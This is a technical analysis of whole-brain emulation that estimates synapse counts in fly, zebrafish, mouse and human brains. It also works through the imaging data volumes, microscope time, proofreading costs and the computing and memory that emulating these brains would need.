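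Each synapse is an output of one neuron and an input of another, so adding up both for every neuron counts each synapse twice. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, therefore halves the product of neurons and synapses per neuron. Halving is correct for per-neuron figures that include both inputs and outputs, but many published figures are a number of synapses divided by a number of neurons and need no halving. Nowinski's lowest value, 1,000 synapses per neuron, is of this kind. It matches a textbook total of 100 trillion synapses for about 100 billion neurons, which halving reduces to 50 trillion.

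### The fruit fly

Dorkenwald and colleagues report 54.5 million synapses between the 139,255 neurons of the FlyWire brain (rounded to 50 million in their abstract), or about 390 per neuron. The software detected about 130 million synapses in the same images. Many of the other 75 million presumably involve fragments that no one has joined to a proofread neuron, and some must be false detections. If more than 55 million of them are real, an emulation built from the published wiring would lack more than half of the fly's synapses.

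The count also depends on how people define a synapse. In a fly, one release site usually faces several receiving neurons, and Dorkenwald and colleagues count each link between a release site and a receiving site separately. For the hemibrain, an earlier map of about half of a female fly's brain, *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* reports 64 million receiving sites and 9.5 million release sites, an average of 6.7 to one. Dorkenwald and colleagues give 14 million synapses for the same map, counting only those between neurons that lie almost wholly inside it, while Januszewski and Jain give 21 million connections. Comparing two brains using different definitions could easily produce an error of a factor of six.

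"Connection" can also mean a pair of neurons joined by any number of synapses. MRC LMB's *Whole brain connectome of fruit fly is most complex brain ever mapped* gives "over 15 million synaptic connections" for the FlyWire brain, which is probably the number of connected pairs. If so, each pair shares about 3.6 synapses on average. Many analyses ignore pairs with fewer than five synapses, because a single false detection can make two unconnected neurons look connected. According to *The exponential distance rule-based network model predicts topology*, the developers of the detection software claimed about 95 per cent accuracy for the connections that remain. With this threshold, *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* counts 2.6 million connections among 127,978 neurons, about 20 per neuron.

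The right count depends on the model. A point neuron has no internal shape, so a program can usually add up all the synapses between two neurons and store one strength for the pair. The memory it needs then depends on the number of connected pairs, which is 15 million or fewer. A compartment model has to record where on the neuron each synapse sits, so it needs all 54.5 million synapses.

Better software could change these figures, especially for some sensory neurons. *New Synapse Detection in the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* describes new neural networks that searched the FlyWire images again. The original software performed poorly on synapses between two axons, complicated synapses with many receivers, and neurons that look dark under the microscope. The new networks did much better on difficult cells such as light receptors and about as well as the original software in ordinary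 regions.

Januszewski and Jain give 125 million synaptic connections for the male fly's brain and nerve cord, or 750 per neuron. This is more than twice the female total, and including the nerve cord is unlikely to explain the difference. The male map has about 27,000 more neurons, and each of these additional neurons would need about 2,600 synapses to account for the gap, more than six times the female average. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in how the two teams detected synapses and assigned them to neurons.

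The fly also shows why a synapse density should be multiplied only by the volume it applies to. Dorkenwald and colleagues report 130 million synapses, which works out to 7.4 per cubic micrometre in the 0.0175 mm³ of neuropil, the tissue where branches meet and form synapses. Multiplying that density by the whole brain's 0.04 mm³ would give almost 300 million.

### The larval zebrafish

Zanichelli and colleagues found no reliable synapse count for the larval zebrafish, but Petkova and colleagues have since made a brain-wide count possible. In their seven-day-old fish, software detected 29.5 million synapses from axons onto dendrites and 9.5 million from axons onto other axons. The "30 million synapses" in their abstract refers only to the axon-to-dendrite synapses.

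About 15 per cent of the 39 million detections are probably false. Removing them leaves about 33 million synapses, or 290 for each of the fish's 116,000 neurons. The true number of synapses could be higher, because this correction does not add back any that the software missed. The number per neuron could also be lower, because 116,000 is a minimum count of the neurons.

The total synapse count is currently more useful than the wiring data. In an average region, software has linked more than 30 per cent of synapses to the cell body of the receiving neuron, but fewer than 2 per cent to that of the sending neuron. The count is enough to estimate how much memory a model of this fish would need, but most of the connections the model would store are still unknown.

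### The mouse

The best mouse measurement comes from MICrONS, a project that recorded activity in a piece of one mouse's visual cortex and then imaged the piece with electron microscopes. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) reports 524 million detected synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues give 523 million synapses (the difference comes from rounding) and about 120,000 neurons, or about 4,400 synapses per neuron.

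To test the detector, people marked 8,611 synapses by hand in 70 small parts of the sample. The comparison gave a precision of 96 per cent, the share of detected synapses that are real, and a recall of 89 per cent, the share of real synapses that the software found. Both errors can be corrected together:

524 million × 0.96 / 0.89 ≈ 565 million.

The sample measured 1.3 by 0.87 by 0.82 mm in the living brain, or 0.93 mm³, though it is usually described as a cubic millimetre. This volume gives a corrected density of about 0.61 synapses per cubic micrometre, well below the usual figure of 1. Part of the difference may arise because large samples include cell bodies and blood vessels, which researchers often avoid when choosing small samples.

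The simplest estimate for the whole brain treats the sample as exactly 1 mm³ and multiplies 523 million synapses per mm³ by a brain volume of 440 mm³. This gives 2.3 × 10¹¹ synapses, or 3,300 per neuron if the brain has 70 million neurons. Using the corrected density raises the total to 2.7 × 10¹¹. Multiplying 4,400 synapses per neuron by the neuron count instead gives 3.1 × 10¹¹ for 70 million neurons and 2.2 × 10¹¹ for the lower count of 50 million.

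These totals are close to one another, but they are all based on the assumption that the rest of the brain resembles visual cortex. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* reports that only about 15 to 25 per cent of a mammal's brain neurons are in the neocortex. Most of the others are in the cerebellum. The most common neurons there, granule cells, are tiny and typically receive only a few inputs each, while the much rarer Purkinje cells can each receive more than 100,000.

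The 19 mice in Herculano-Houzel and colleagues' 2015 study had an average of 30.7 million neurons in a cerebellum of about 63 mm³. At 4,400 synapses per neuron, the cerebellum would have 135 billion synapses, but at the cortex sample's uncorrected synapse density, it would have only 36 billion. The two methods agree for the cortex sample because both use its data, but they differ almost fourfold for the cerebellum, where neurons are packed much more closely.

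Both results are estimates, not measurements of the cerebellum. The volume method avoids assigning thousands of inputs to every granule cell, but it assumes that synapses are as dense on average in the cerebellum as in the cortex. There is no reason to expect this, because one layer of the cerebellum consists largely of cell bodies and another largely of synapses. A better estimate would count synapses separately in each layer.

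### The human

The usual figure for the human neocortex is 164 trillion synapses, from Tang and colleagues (2001). Dividing this by the 16.3 billion cortical neurons that Azevedo and colleagues counted gives about 10,000 synapses per neuron, while using Castro-Fonseca and colleagues' lower count of 10.2 billion gives about 16,000.

Shapson-Coe and colleagues (2024) described a sample of human temporal cortex with about 150 million synapses in 1.05 mm³, or 0.14 per cubic micrometre, less than a quarter of the corrected density in the mouse. At that density, an adult's cortical grey matter, which is typically about 500 to 600 cm³, would contain 71 to 86 trillion synapses, about half of Tang and colleagues' estimate.

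Scaling up by neuron count instead of volume brings the sample much closer to Tang and colleagues' estimate. The sample has about 16,000 neurons, which works out to about 9,400 synapses per neuron. Multiplying by 16.3 billion neurons gives 153 trillion synapses, within 7 per cent of their figure. The two methods disagree because the sample has only about half the neuron density implied by 16.3 billion neurons in 550 cm³ of grey matter. The piece may come from an unusually sparse area, and any white matter in it would lower its density of both neurons and synapses.

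The cortex may also have fewer neurons than Azevedo and colleagues found. With 10.2 billion neurons, the neuron method gives 96 trillion synapses, not far above the volume method. One piece of one person's brain is not enough to decide this, so 164 trillion remains a reasonable figure for the neocortex, but the true number could be closer to 100 trillion.

Estimates for the whole brain usually run from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses. Nowinski considers a wider range, with 30 to 138 billion neurons and 1,000 to 30,000 synapses per neuron. Multiplying the two low figures and the two high figures, then halving each product, gives a range of 15 trillion to 2,070 trillion synapses.

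Much of this range is implausible. A total of 100 trillion for the whole brain is less than Tang and colleagues found in the neocortex alone. A total of 1,000 trillion would leave about 836 trillion outside the neocortex. White matter has few synapses, so nearly all of these would have to be in the cerebellum and the rest of the brain below the cortex. Those regions together had a volume of about 260 cm³ in the four men whose brains Azevedo and colleagues studied, so the density there would be 3.2 synapses per cubic micrometre, about three times the usual figure for mammalian cortex. A few hundred trillion is therefore a better estimate for the whole brain, though it includes a large guess for the cerebellum.

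### Mice, monkeys and people

On the figures above, an average neuron has about 390 synapses in the fly brain, 290 in the larval zebrafish, 4,400 in the mouse cortex sample and 9,400 in the human one. However, direct comparisons between mice and primates do not show that the number of synapses per neuron simply increases with the size of the mammal.

In 2021, a group led by Gregg Wildenberg compared neurons from adult macaques and adult mice. UChicago News reports that they studied 107 macaque and 81 mouse neurons from layer 2/3, near the surface of the primary visual cortex. The macaque neurons received two to five times fewer synapses. They identified almost 6,000 synapses in the macaque samples and over 9,700 in the mouse samples, or about 56 and 120 per neuron. Whole neurons receive far more synapses than this, so the comparison must be based on parts of neurons.

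The group suggested that large brains have fewer synapses per neuron because synapses use so much energy. They trained artificial neural networks with penalties that imitated the energy used by signals and synapses, and the larger networks became sparser. This shows that an energy limit could produce the difference, but not that it did so in macaques.

Age matters as well. Wildenberg, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Isochronic development of cortical synapses in primates and mice*, counted synapses on dendritic spines, the small bumps where most excitatory inputs arrive. In layer 2/3 of the primary visual cortex they found:

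| Animal and age | Spine synapses per micrometre of dendrite |
|---|---|
| Mouse, 14 days | 0.87 |
| Mouse, 105 days | 2.10 |
| Macaque, 75 days | 2.44 |
| Macaque, about 8 years | 0.86 |

The 105-day-old mouse had about 2.4 times as many dendritic spines as the adult macaque, but slightly fewer than the young macaque. The difference between the mouse and the adult macaque was larger on cell bodies, with 72 synapses in the mouse and 16 in the macaque. Each dataset came from a single animal, and the spine counts came from only 15 to 20 pieces of dendrite, each 10 micrometres long. But the decline with age in the macaque is as large as the difference between the two species, so a synapse count from a young animal is a poor basis for emulating an adult brain.

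Loomba and colleagues (2022) found almost the opposite in *Connectomic comparison of mouse and human cortex*. They compared five mouse datasets with two from macaques and two from humans, which together contained about 1.6 million synapses. The human samples were temporal and frontal cortex that surgeons had removed from two people to reach tumours. Pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, received about 12,000 inputs in mice and 15,000 in humans, a quarter more.

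The choice of region probably explains much of the disagreement. *The meso-connectomes of mouse, marmoset, and macaque* reviews evidence that neurons in the mouse's visual and frontal cortex have more spines than those in the macaque's primary visual cortex, but fewer than those in part of the macaque's prefrontal cortex. Wildenberg's group studied the primary visual cortex, where macaque neurons have relatively few synapses. A study of the prefrontal cortex could have given the opposite result.

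Comparisons with other rodents make the visual cortex look even less typical. *Pyramidal cell development* reports that visual neurons have more than ten times as many spines on their lower dendrites in the cane rat, a large African rodent, as in the macaque. *Pyramidal cells in V1 of African rodents are bigger* adds that these neurons have more spines in rodents with larger brains, but roughly the same number in primates of any brain size. In the prefrontal cortex of primates, however, the number rises as that region gets larger. A scaling rule from one area of the cortex may therefore fail in another area of the same brain.

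Loomba and colleagues' figure for mice also fits poorly with MICrONS. Even after correction for detection errors, that sample has only about 4,700 synapses per neuron. If its pyramidal neurons received 12,000 each, they could make up at most 39 per cent of the neurons, but they are usually the large majority. Visual cortex may differ from the areas in the other mouse datasets. The method could also matter, because an estimate for a whole cell depends on both the length of its dendrites and the spacing of synapses along them.

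### What happens if synapses per neuron stay constant

The table applies values from different tissues to a human cortex with 16.3 billion neurons.

| Source of the value | Synapses per neuron | Human cortex, trillions |
|---|---|---|
| Fly brain | 390 | 6 |
| Mouse visual cortex, divided by two to five | 880–2,200 | 14–36 |
| Mouse visual cortex | 4,400 | 72 |
| Human temporal cortex sample | 9,400 | 153 |
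| Human pyramidal neurons | 15,000 | 245 |

The second row shows the total if Wildenberg's result for macaque visual cortex held throughout the human cortex. That total is less than a quarter of Tang and colleagues' estimate, so the result almost certainly doesn't hold throughout. The total in the last row is probably too high, because it treats every neuron as pyramidal. Even without the fly, the totals differ by a factor of 17. Neuron counts for the human cortex vary less. Nowinski lists published figures from 2.6 to 32 billion, a factor of about 12, but most studies give between 10 and 20 billion.

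The number of synapses per neuron varies widely even within the cortex. Nowinski cites work by DeFelipe that found about 16,000 in layer IV and 57,000 in part of layer III. The average across all layers was almost 30,000, three times the figure from the human temporal cortex sample. That average came from only 158 neurons, so it is a weak basis for estimating the number of synapses in a whole brain.

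A safer way to estimate a brain's synapse count is to multiply each region's neuron count by the number of synapses per neuron measured there in adults of the same species, then add the results. For the human brain, the missing measurement that matters most is the cerebellum's. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, so each additional 1,000 synapses per neuron would add 69 trillion synapses to the total.

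## From volume to imaging, data and tracing costs

Counts of neurons and synapses show how large a brain's wiring diagram is, but not which neurons connect to which. To find that out, researchers have to image the whole brain in enough detail to see its synapses, then trace every neuron through the images.

### Voxels and bytes

The size of the raw image data is

bytes = brain volume ÷ voxel volume × bytes per voxel.

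At two bytes per voxel, images of a cubic millimetre of tissue take up 2 petabytes (2,000 terabytes) if the voxels are 10 nanometres (nm) wide, and 128 terabytes if they are 25 nm wide. The table applies the formula to all four brains, using the round figure of 500 mm³ for the mouse.

| Brain | Volume | Voxels at 10 nm | Data at 10 nm | Data at 25 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 0.04 mm³ | 4 × 10¹³ | 80 terabytes | 5 terabytes |
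| Zebrafish larva | 0.08 mm³ | 8 × 10¹³ | 160 terabytes | 10 terabytes |
| Mouse | 500 mm³ | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 1 exabyte | 64 petabytes |
| Human | 1.2 million mm³ | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 2.4 zettabytes | 154 exabytes |

An exabyte is 1,000 petabytes, and a zettabyte is 1,000 exabytes. Images of a human brain of 1,000 to 1,400 cm³ at 10 nm resolution would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of about 16 zettabytes for all the digital storage in the world in 2025, so one brain's images would fill about 15 per cent of it.

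Two projects come close to the formula's 2 petabytes per cubic millimetre. Shapson-Coe and colleagues' 1.05 mm³ sample of human cortex produced 1.4 petabytes, or 1.3 per cubic millimetre. A Harvard-led project expects 25 petabytes from 10 mm³ of mouse hippocampus, or 2.5 per cubic millimetre. The voxels in the human sample measured 4 by 4 by 33 nm, because an electron microscope resolves fine detail across a slice but no depth detail finer than the slice's thickness. The formula works for voxels of any shape, since it uses only their volume.

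Because voxel volume is the cube of voxel width, halving the width multiplies the data by eight. Published volumes for the mouse brain range from 420 to 500 mm³, a difference of 19 per cent, and widening the voxels from 10 to 10.6 nm would offset it. The larval zebrafish brain may have only half the volume usually given for it, but that would change the amount of data much less than the choice between 10 and 25 nm voxels, which changes it almost 16-fold.

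Researchers usually ask for voxels of 10 to 20 nm. The thinnest axons are about 50 nm wide, so they would be only two voxels across at 25 nm. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) assumes that tracing could work with cubic voxels up to 18 nm wide and that each voxel takes one byte, which gives 85.7 petabytes for a mouse brain and 205.7 exabytes for a human one. These totals are about a twelfth of the 10 nm figures in the table for the same brain volumes.

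### Storage and compression

Collins and colleagues price hard disks at $11 per terabyte, so the disks would cost $942,700 for their mouse brain and almost $2.3 billion for their human brain. At 10 nm and two bytes per voxel, the disks would cost $11 million for the mouse brain and $26 billion for the human brain. Backup copies would double or triple the amount of storage.

Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, estimates that keeping one mouse brain's raw images in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, about 90 times the price of buying disks to hold them. Cloud companies charge for as long as the data stay there, and the price also covers computers, electricity and staff. Comparisons of storage costs therefore depend on how long the data will be kept as well as how much there is.

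Compression could cut all these figures. Li and colleagues (2024) shrank electron microscope images by up to 128 times without noticeably harming the later tracing. At that ratio, the mouse's data would shrink from one exabyte to 8 petabytes and the human's from 2.4 zettabytes to 19 exabytes. Making the voxels five times wider would save about as much storage but would hide the synapses.

The 128-fold figure is best treated as an upper limit, because it comes from a test of tracing and an emulation may need details that tracing does not. Zanichelli and colleagues advise keeping enough of the raw data in the first whole-brain maps to show structures inside cells, such as the tiny sacs that hold chemical signals, because no one yet knows which details matter. Imaging extra molecules in separate colours would also require more storage, with 30 colours needing 30 times as much as one.

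Moving the data is less of a problem. Imaging a human brain in one year would produce about 600 terabits per second, or about 5 after 128-fold compression. Google has demonstrated data-centre networks that carry 13,000 terabits per second.

### Microscope time

To turn volume into microscope time, a planner divides the brain's volume by the volume that one microscope can image in a year. Collins and colleagues give speeds and prices for three electron microscope systems:

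- Yin and colleagues imaged 1 mm³ in six months with six converted microscopes that cost $250,000 each.
- Shapson-Coe and colleagues took 326 days to image their human sample with one $4 million microscope that scans with 61 beams at once.
- Zheng and colleagues built four microscopes for $500,000 each, and expect them to image 1 mm³ in 37 days if they run 65 per cent of the time.

For the third system, Collins and colleagues use a speed of 0.3 mm³ per month for each microscope. But four microscopes that take 37 days work out to about 0.2 mm³ per month each, so the higher speed seems to assume that the microscopes never stop. The table uses the lower speed. It also includes several planning figures, explained below.

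| Basis | mm³ per microscope per year | Microscope-years for a mouse | Microscope-years for a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, measured | 0.33 | 1,500 | 3.6 million |
| Allen Institute project, planned | 1 | 500 | 1.2 million |
| Shapson-Coe and colleagues, measured | 1.1 | 438 | 1.05 million |
| Zheng and colleagues, projected | 2.5 | 200 | 490,000 |
| 30,000 microscopes for a human brain | 4 | 125 | 300,000 |
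| Wellcome, planned | 5 | 100 | 240,000 |
| 91-beam microscope, calculated | 6.3 | 80 | 190,000 |

The Wellcome row comes from *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report by the British research charity Wellcome on what it would take to map a whole mouse brain. According to Schons, the report estimated that imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 to $300 million. The five-year estimate assumes that each microscope works more than four times as fast as Shapson-Coe and colleagues' did. At the slower speed, 20 would take 22 years.

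The New York Times (2025) reported that mapping a whole mouse brain would take "decades or centuries" with current methods. Imaging alone would take that long in a laboratory with a few microscopes, but not in one with hundreds.

The last row assumes a newer microscope with 91 beams. It can record 3.6 billion voxels per second in bursts, but Zanichelli and colleagues put its long-run average at 100 to 200 million because of downtime and sample changes. The table uses 200 million, and using 100 million would double the imaging time.

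Zanichelli and colleagues also describe an Allen Institute project that plans to image up to 10 mm³ of mouse brain in five years with two of these microscopes. They say that a whole mouse brain would take about 40 to 50 microscopes over the same period, but scaling directly from the project gives 84 to 100, because the brain is 42 to 50 times the planned volume and the project has two microscopes. They may have scaled by volume without multiplying by two. At their own long-run speed for this kind of microscope, however, 16 to 32 would be enough. The project also has to develop its methods, so its microscopes will probably not be imaging for the full five years.

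For a human brain, they cite an estimate of 30,000 microscopes running for ten years. At the speed Shapson-Coe and colleagues achieved, imaging the brain in that time would take about 105,000 microscopes. Advanced electron microscopes cost $0.5 million to $10 million each, so 30,000 would cost $15 billion to $300 billion, and maintaining them for three to five years could cost about as much again.

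On a fixed budget, many slower microscopes can image a brain sooner than a few faster ones. With $100 million, a laboratory could buy 25 of Shapson-Coe and colleagues' microscopes and image a mouse brain in 17.5 years. It could instead buy 400 of Yin and colleagues' slower microscopes and finish in less than four years, or 200 of Zheng and colleagues' and finish in about one year if they reach their projected speed.

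Slicing takes much less time. Collins and colleagues describe an automated system that can prepare 0.16 mm³ a day, so a single machine could slice a mouse brain in about 8.6 years. The harder problem is avoiding folds, cracks and lost slices, because damage to a slice can break the path of every neuron that passes through it.

### Tracing the neurons

A 1 mm axon crosses 50,000 slices of 20 nm each, and one mistake by the tracing software can cut off everything beyond it. Suppose the software makes r mistakes per millimetre at random. A neuron with L millimetres of branches will then have r × L mistakes on average, and the chance that it has none is e^(−rL). If r were 0.1, the software would trace 90 per cent of neurons with 1 mm of branches perfectly, but fewer than 1 per cent of those with 50 mm.

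Proofreading time should therefore scale with the combined length of all the branches, which is the number of neurons multiplied by the average branch length per neuron. The fly and the mouse provide a rough test. At 20 to 30 minutes per neuron, a fly brain needs 23 to 35 person-years of proofreading, assuming 2,000 working hours per year. A mouse brain has 500 times as many neurons and about 11,000 times the volume. Scaling the fly estimate by neuron number gives 12,000 to 18,000 person-years for the mouse, and scaling it by volume gives about 260,000 to 390,000.

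Wellcome estimates about 100,000 person-years for the mouse, between the two results but closer to the one based on volume. That makes sense because neurons' branches fill much of the brain, so a larger volume contains more length to trace even if it has fewer neurons.

Wellcome's figure works out to about 2.9 hours per mouse neuron, much less than the 40 hours that Schons gives. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that the 40 hours are for the nearby axon branches of a pyramidal neuron in the cortex, one of the hardest cells to trace. Most mouse neurons are in the cerebellum and are much smaller. If all 70 million neurons took 40 hours each, tracing them would take 1.4 million person-years. By Wellcome's estimate, a mouse brain would take about 3,000 to 4,000 times as much work as a fly brain, whereas the 40-hour figure implies a ratio of 40,000 or more.

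The Wellcome report estimated that proofreading a mouse brain would cost $7 to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron. A pyramidal neuron costs more, at $400 for 40 hours of work at $10 an hour. A laboratory that hires a tracing service may pay $500 to $1,000.

Payne, drawing on the same report, says that proofreading accounts for more than 95 per cent of the cost of mapping a mouse brain. Payne also lists about $300 million for imaging and $800 million for aligning the images and dividing them into cells. With those figures, proofreading would be 95 per cent of the total only if it cost the full $21 billion. At $7 billion, it would be 86 per cent. Automating all the proofreading would still leave costs of about $1.1 billion.

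For the human brain, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* starts from the 3.5 hours per neuron that experts spent on Shapson-Coe and colleagues' sample. Multiplying by 86 billion neurons gives 300 billion hours, or 150 million person-years. This could be too low, because the sample was a slab only 0.17 mm thick, so most of its neurons had lost many of their branches, and whole cells would take longer. It could also be too high, because about 80 per cent of human neurons are in the cerebellum, where the typical cell is much smaller than those in the sample.

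### Cost per neuron

Zanichelli and colleagues also compare projects by their total cost per neuron, including preparation, imaging and tracing. After adjusting for inflation, they estimate about $16,500 for the first worm connectome, published in 1986, and about $100 for recent work on the larval zebrafish. Multiplying $100 by the number of neurons gives $7 billion for a mouse and $8.6 trillion for a human.

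But the cost per neuron in a fish is a poor guide to the cost in a mammal, because mammalian brains have more volume per neuron. On the usual figures, a larval zebrafish has 800 µm³ of brain per neuron, a mouse 6,300 and a human 14,000. If the whole cost scaled with volume, $100 per fish neuron would correspond to about $790 per mouse neuron and $1,750 per human neuron, or $55 billion for a mouse brain and $150 trillion for a human brain. The mouse total is fairly close to the $70 billion implied by Schons's estimate of about $1,000 per rodent neuron for proofreading alone.

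Scaling by volume may overestimate the cost of larger connectomes, because part of a fish project's cost goes on software and methods that a larger project could reuse. Even so, the cost per neuron would have to fall very far. Schons calculates that for a connectome to cost $1 billion, the total cost per neuron would have to be about $10 for the mouse and one cent for the human.

In their short summary, Zanichelli and colleagues forecast that the cost will fall to about $1 per neuron by 2030. At that price, a mouse brain would cost $70 million and a human brain $86 billion. But the cost took about 40 years to fall 165-fold, and the forecast requires another 100-fold fall in about five. That could happen only if software takes over nearly all the proofreading, even for neurons much larger than a fish's.

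### Automated proofreading

The largest reported improvement so far is PATHFINDER, which Google Research released in May 2025. It generates many possible ways to join neuron fragments. A second model, trained on thousands of neurons that people had checked, then assesses whether each resulting shape looks like a real cell.

Zanichelli and colleagues report that PATHFINDER makes proofreading 84 times faster, and Schons gives the speed as 67,200 µm³ of tissue per hour. If that means an hour of a person's work, proofreading a 500 mm³ mouse brain would take about 3,700 person-years and cost $74 million at $10 an hour. A human brain would take about 9 million person-years and cost $180 billion. These figures assume PATHFINDER works equally well everywhere, but the 84-fold gain came from high-quality images made with one method.

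Other tests show smaller gains, or measure them differently. In a newer set of images from the mouse hippocampus, proofreading one type of axon became five times more efficient, which could cut the cost per cortical pyramidal neuron from $400 to about $80. Collins and colleagues describe RoboEM, a program that corrects errors at an estimated 1/400 of the cost of equally accurate human work. Its developers compared the price of computing with the price of labour, so a project that still needs people to check the results would save less.

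In *Autoproof* (September 2025), Huang, Katz and colleagues still called manual work the bottleneck for mapping larger brains and for comparing several brains. Brown, Farkas and colleagues say much the same in *ConnectomeBench2* (2026). They released more than 716,000 expert proofreading decisions on mouse, human, zebrafish and fly neurons, and trained a single model on them to correct both splits and mergers.

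Januszewski and Jain report that adding artificial neurons to the training data has made PATHFINDER faster and more accurate. But they say that checking and labelling even a fly brain, which is thousands of times smaller than a mouse's, still took years of human effort as of September 2026.

### X-rays and expanded tissue

X-rays can pass through much thicker pieces of tissue than electrons can, so X-ray imaging requires far fewer slices. SYNAPSE, a collaboration of laboratories in the Asia-Pacific region, has imaged 1 mm³ per minute with synchrotrons, large machines that produce intense X-rays. At that speed, one beam could image a human brain in 2.3 years. However, the planned resolution is 300 nm, which is too coarse to show synapses. Dividing the same volume into 10 nm voxels instead of 300 nm ones would give 27,000 times as many voxels.

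X-rays can also show synapses. In 2023, Bosch and colleagues reached a resolution finer than 40 nm, but only in very small samples. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that imaging a human brain at this method's speed would take millions of years.

Expansion microscopy is closer to practical use. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells in water and pulls everything apart evenly, so an ordinary light microscope can resolve details that would otherwise be too small. In 2025, Tavakoli and colleagues used a form of expansion microscopy called LICONN to enlarge mouse brain tissue about 16 times in each direction. They imaged about 0.001 mm³ of the original tissue in 6.5 hours, with a resolution of about 20 nm across and 50 nm in depth.

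Running continuously, LICONN would image about 1.3 mm³ a year. That is slightly more than Shapson-Coe and colleagues achieved with a $4 million electron microscope, and LICONN's microscope costs a few hundred thousand dollars. The comparison slightly favors LICONN, because its voxels are larger and its speed is based on a single short run. At that rate, imaging a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years.

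ExA-SPIM, a light microscope that costs $175,000 to $250,000, records voxels 56 times faster than LICONN. It has imaged whole mouse brains in 24 hours per colour, but not in enough detail to trace every neuron. No one has yet built a system that combines its speed with LICONN's resolution, but such a system would need about 16,000 microscope-years to image a human brain.

Expanded tissue can also make tracing easier. PRISM, a method from the nonprofit E11 Bio, uses viruses to make each neuron produce a random combination of 18 proteins, which researchers stain and read as a barcode. If fragments on either side of a damaged slice have the same barcode, they probably belong to the same cell. In a test on mouse hippocampus, the barcodes made automatic tracing eight times more accurate.

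Eighteen proteins allow 2¹⁸, or 262,144, combinations, so about 270 neurons in a mouse brain would share each barcode even if the combinations were spread evenly. That may be acceptable, since software can usually distinguish cells that are far apart. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that with 25 proteins, only about 10 million of a human brain's 80 billion neurons would have the same barcode as a neuron they connect to.

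Getting the barcodes into the cells is harder. One of the better viruses reaches only 5 to 20 per cent of brain cells when injected into the blood. The neurons must also make the proteins while alive, so this method cannot be used on an already preserved brain.

Supporters of these methods predict large savings. Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, say that a mouse connectome could soon cost closer to $30 million, or about 43 cents per neuron. Schons estimates the cost of a mouse connectome at $100 million over five years in one place and in the low hundreds of millions in another, and the cost of a first human connectome at about $100 billion. Payne works on PRISM at E11 Bio, so the lowest estimate comes partly from one of the method's developers. The PRISM test covered about 0.01 mm³, roughly 1/50,000 of the volume of a mouse brain.

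## From neurons and synapses to computing power and memory

To emulate a brain from its wiring diagram, a computer has to calculate what every neuron and synapse does from one moment to the next and store their changing states. Published estimates of the computing power needed for a human brain range from about 10¹² to 10⁴³ operations per second. Nearly all of that range comes from different assumptions about how much computation each neuron or synapse requires, since researchers disagree far less about how many there are.

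### The formulas

The usual measure of computing power is FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. One operation is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers.

A program advances a brain model in small steps of time. In a time-based simulation, it updates every neuron and every synapse at each step, which requires

FLOP/s = (N × a + S × b) / Δt

Here N is the number of neurons, a is the number of operations needed to update one neuron, S is the number of synapses, b is the number needed to update one synapse, and Δt is the time step in seconds. With a commonly used step of 0.1 milliseconds, the program makes 10,000 updates a second. The formula gives the computing power needed to run in real time. A computer with a tenth of that power would take ten seconds to simulate each second of brain activity.

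The value of a depends on the neuron model. One of the simplest is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a point neuron whose voltage V changes with its input I and otherwise leaks back towards a resting value V₀. When V crosses a threshold, the program records a spike and resets the voltage. Each update is

new V = V + k × (V₀ − V + I)

where k is a constant that depends on the time step. This takes four operations, which comes to 4 per millisecond with 1 ms steps and 40 with 0.1 ms steps. Zanichelli and colleagues give the same range for this model.

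At most steps no spike arrives at a given synapse, so much of the work of updating it is unnecessary. An event-driven simulation calculates a synapse only when a spike reaches it:

FLOP/s = N × a / Δt + S × r × e

The new terms are r, the average number of spikes that reach a synapse each second, and e, the number of operations needed to process one spike at a synapse. The value of r is the neurons' average firing rate, weighted toward those with more outgoing synapses.

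Updating synapses only when spikes arrive can greatly reduce the computation needed to emulate a fruit fly's brain. Suppose each of the 139,255 neurons in the FlyWire map takes 4 operations per update, and each of its 54.5 million synapses takes 10. With updates every 0.1 ms, the neurons need 5.6 billion FLOP/s and the synapses 5.5 trillion, or 99.9 per cent of the total. If the neurons averaged five spikes a second and each arriving spike took 10 operations, event-driven synapses would need only 2.7 billion FLOP/s, about half as much as the neurons.

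Memory follows a similar formula:

bytes = N × m + S × q

where m is the memory for one neuron and q the memory for one synapse. The firing rate does not appear, because the computer has to store a synapse whether or not it is active.

### The roadmap's levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven possible levels of detail for an emulation and estimated the computing power for eight of them. At each level they multiplied the number of units by the operations per unit and the time steps per second. The table gives their figures for a human brain, as printed.

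| Level | What the model tracks | Units | Operations per unit per step | Steps per second | FLOP/s | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹³ connections | 1 | 10² | 10¹⁵ | 50 terabytes |
| 4 | spikes of single neurons | 10¹⁵ connections | 10 | 10³ | 10¹⁸ | 8 petabytes |
| 5 | voltages and currents within neurons | 10¹⁵ compartments | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²² | 10 petabytes |
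| 6 | also small molecules | 10¹⁸ concentrations | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁵ | 1 exabyte |
| 7 | also proteins | 10¹⁹ concentrations | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁶ | 10 exabytes |
| 8 | also the states of protein complexes | 10²⁰ states | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁷ | 100 exabytes |
| 9 | also where the complexes are | 10²¹ states | 10³ | 10⁶ | 10³⁰ | 1 zettabyte |
| 10 | single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 10³ | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ | 310,000 zettabytes |

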